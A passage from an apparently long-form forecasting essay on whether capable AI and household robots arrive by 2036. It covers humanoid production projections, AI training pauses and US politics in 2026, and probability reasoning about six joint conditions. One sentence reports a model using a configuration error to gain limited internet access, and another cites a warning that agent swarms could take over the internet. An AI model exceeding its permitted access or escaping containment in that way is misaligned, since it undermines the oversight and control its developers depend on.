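| 7.0 times | 860 million | 1 billion |

The first row uses the growth rate implied by Smart Analytics Global's forecasts of 60,000 robots in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, reported in An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. The second row compares Counterpoint's figure of 50,000 with the 16,000 robots it counted for 2025, according to Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*.

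To reach even Musk's lower figure, production would have to more than quadruple every year for five years. The disputed counts hardly change this, because even starting from 80,000 robots, twice the highest count for half a year, production would have to grow 3.9-fold each year. The 77 million robots made in 2031 would be not far short of the world's annual output of motor vehicles. According to International Business Times, Tesla is aiming for a million humanoids a year, Boston Dynamics plans 30,000 and Figure's factory has a target of 12,000.

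If production kept growing at the 2026 pace, the total would pass 100 million in 2033, only two years late. But few industries keep tripling their output once it reaches millions, and much of today's demand isn't for household or factory work. Counterpoint found that 33.6% of humanoids went into entertainment and shows and 27% into research and producing data, compared with 12.8% in manufacturing and 4.9% in logistics, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). To sell millions of robots, companies will need customers who want to use them for work.

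Musk's numbers are about the widespread stage, and no version of the claim depends on them. A few hundred robots working dependably in ordinary homes would be enough to show that the technology exists. Mass production could help indirectly by making parts cheaper and giving developers more recordings of robots at work.

### Will anyone stop AI development?

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In September it stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Anthropic also paused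 some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

These pauses had little visible effect on the release of new models. The blogger Zvi noted in *AI #195* that by 19 November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's two pauses total 25 days, less than 1% of the time left until the end of 2036.

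On 12 September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny, and warned that swarms of agents could be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis supported him, and Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Hassabis and Musk have backed a slowdown that would make their own forecasts harder to meet. Two months earlier, Musk had said that people probably shouldn't press a button to stop AI even if there were one, Herald Business reported.

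The American government opposes a slowdown. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that industries could regulate themselves, and Vice President JD Vance said that a company that thinks it is building Frankenstein should stop, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. But John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Democrats on a bill to guard against the most catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026).

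Since October the government has set up new bodies but has not changed direction. Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, whose duties include advising on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). AI companies that signed a voluntary agreement with Trump in September have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and want an independent committee to start meeting by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Auditors may find problems that lead a company to pause again, but these arrangements would not force it to.

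The elections of 3 November could matter more. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and in September House Democrats had demanded that Congress cancel a recess to pass AI rules. But Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Arshad reports that voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November. Local opposition may do more than federal action to slow AI in the next few years.

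Stopping development worldwide would also need China's agreement, and Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids. Even a worldwide pause might not make the claim false. If dependable household robots would otherwise arrive in 2033, a two-year pause would delay them to 2035, still in time. If they would otherwise arrive in mid-2036, a pause of a few months could delay them past the deadline.

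### How likely is it that all six conditions hold?

Suppose, for illustration, that each condition has an 80% chance of being met and that none affects the others. The chance that all six hold is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. So someone who finds every step of the argument likely should still bet against the conclusion. Each condition would need a probability of about 89% to give an even chance of meeting all six. The middle version directly needs only four of the conditions, which gives 41% at 80% each.

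Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders made a detailed argument of this kind in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They multiplied the chances of ten events, including the invention of cheap, capable robots (60%), a massive increase in chips and power (46%) and the absence of regulation that derails progress (70%). The result was 0.4%. They required more than any version of the claim here does, because AI had to be cheap and available on a huge scale as well as capable.

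One reply is that the conditions are correlated. If AI becomes dependable at computer work, it can help engineers design better robots, and investors will be keener to pay for chips. As a made-up example, suppose there is a 60% chance that AI research goes well. If it does, each condition has a 95% chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 57.5% chance. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all six hold is 46%, compared with 26% if they were independent.

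Correlation can also make it less likely that all the conditions will be met. The more capable AI becomes, the more likely it is to cause an accident that leads governments to stop it, and the more data centres companies build, the more neighbours object. The six separate figures of 80% are compatible with any joint probability from zero to 80%. A better method is to estimate the probability of each condition assuming the earlier ones have been met. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did this, so the correlation argument alone does not refute their result, though people may find it hard to imagine each assumption fully enough to adjust their estimates.

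The other reply is that long lists of stages make an outcome look less likely than it is, because they ignore other ways of reaching it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is an August 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, which listed six stages Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each stage, Trump had about a 2% chance overall, and he won. One upset doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but Silver's list barely allowed for the possibility that an early success would make the later stages much easier.

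Several of the six conditions have alternatives. A dishwasher cleans plates without anything like a human hand, and manufacturers could design more of the home around what robots can grip. Developers who can't get enough chips may find ways to train models with fewer. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that whenever one of the six conditions fails, an alternative works half the time. The chance of getting past each condition then rises from 80% to 90%, and the chance of getting past all six rises to 53%.

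An alternative route counts only if it meets the same standard, which rules out robots that need help from remote workers. A list can also make success look too likely by leaving out a condition. The six conditions here don't account for a war over Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. Such a war could halt the growth in computing power for years.

The arithmetic is most useful for showing which conditions deserve attention. If five of the six are at 80%, raising one of them to 95% increases the total by only about a fifth. But if the sixth has only a 20% chance and the claim can't hold without it, the total can't exceed 20% even if the other five are certain. The weakest condition is probably robots' dexterity for the middle version and the discoveries for the strong version. A single failed trial can delay a discovery by more than all the pauses of 2026 combined.
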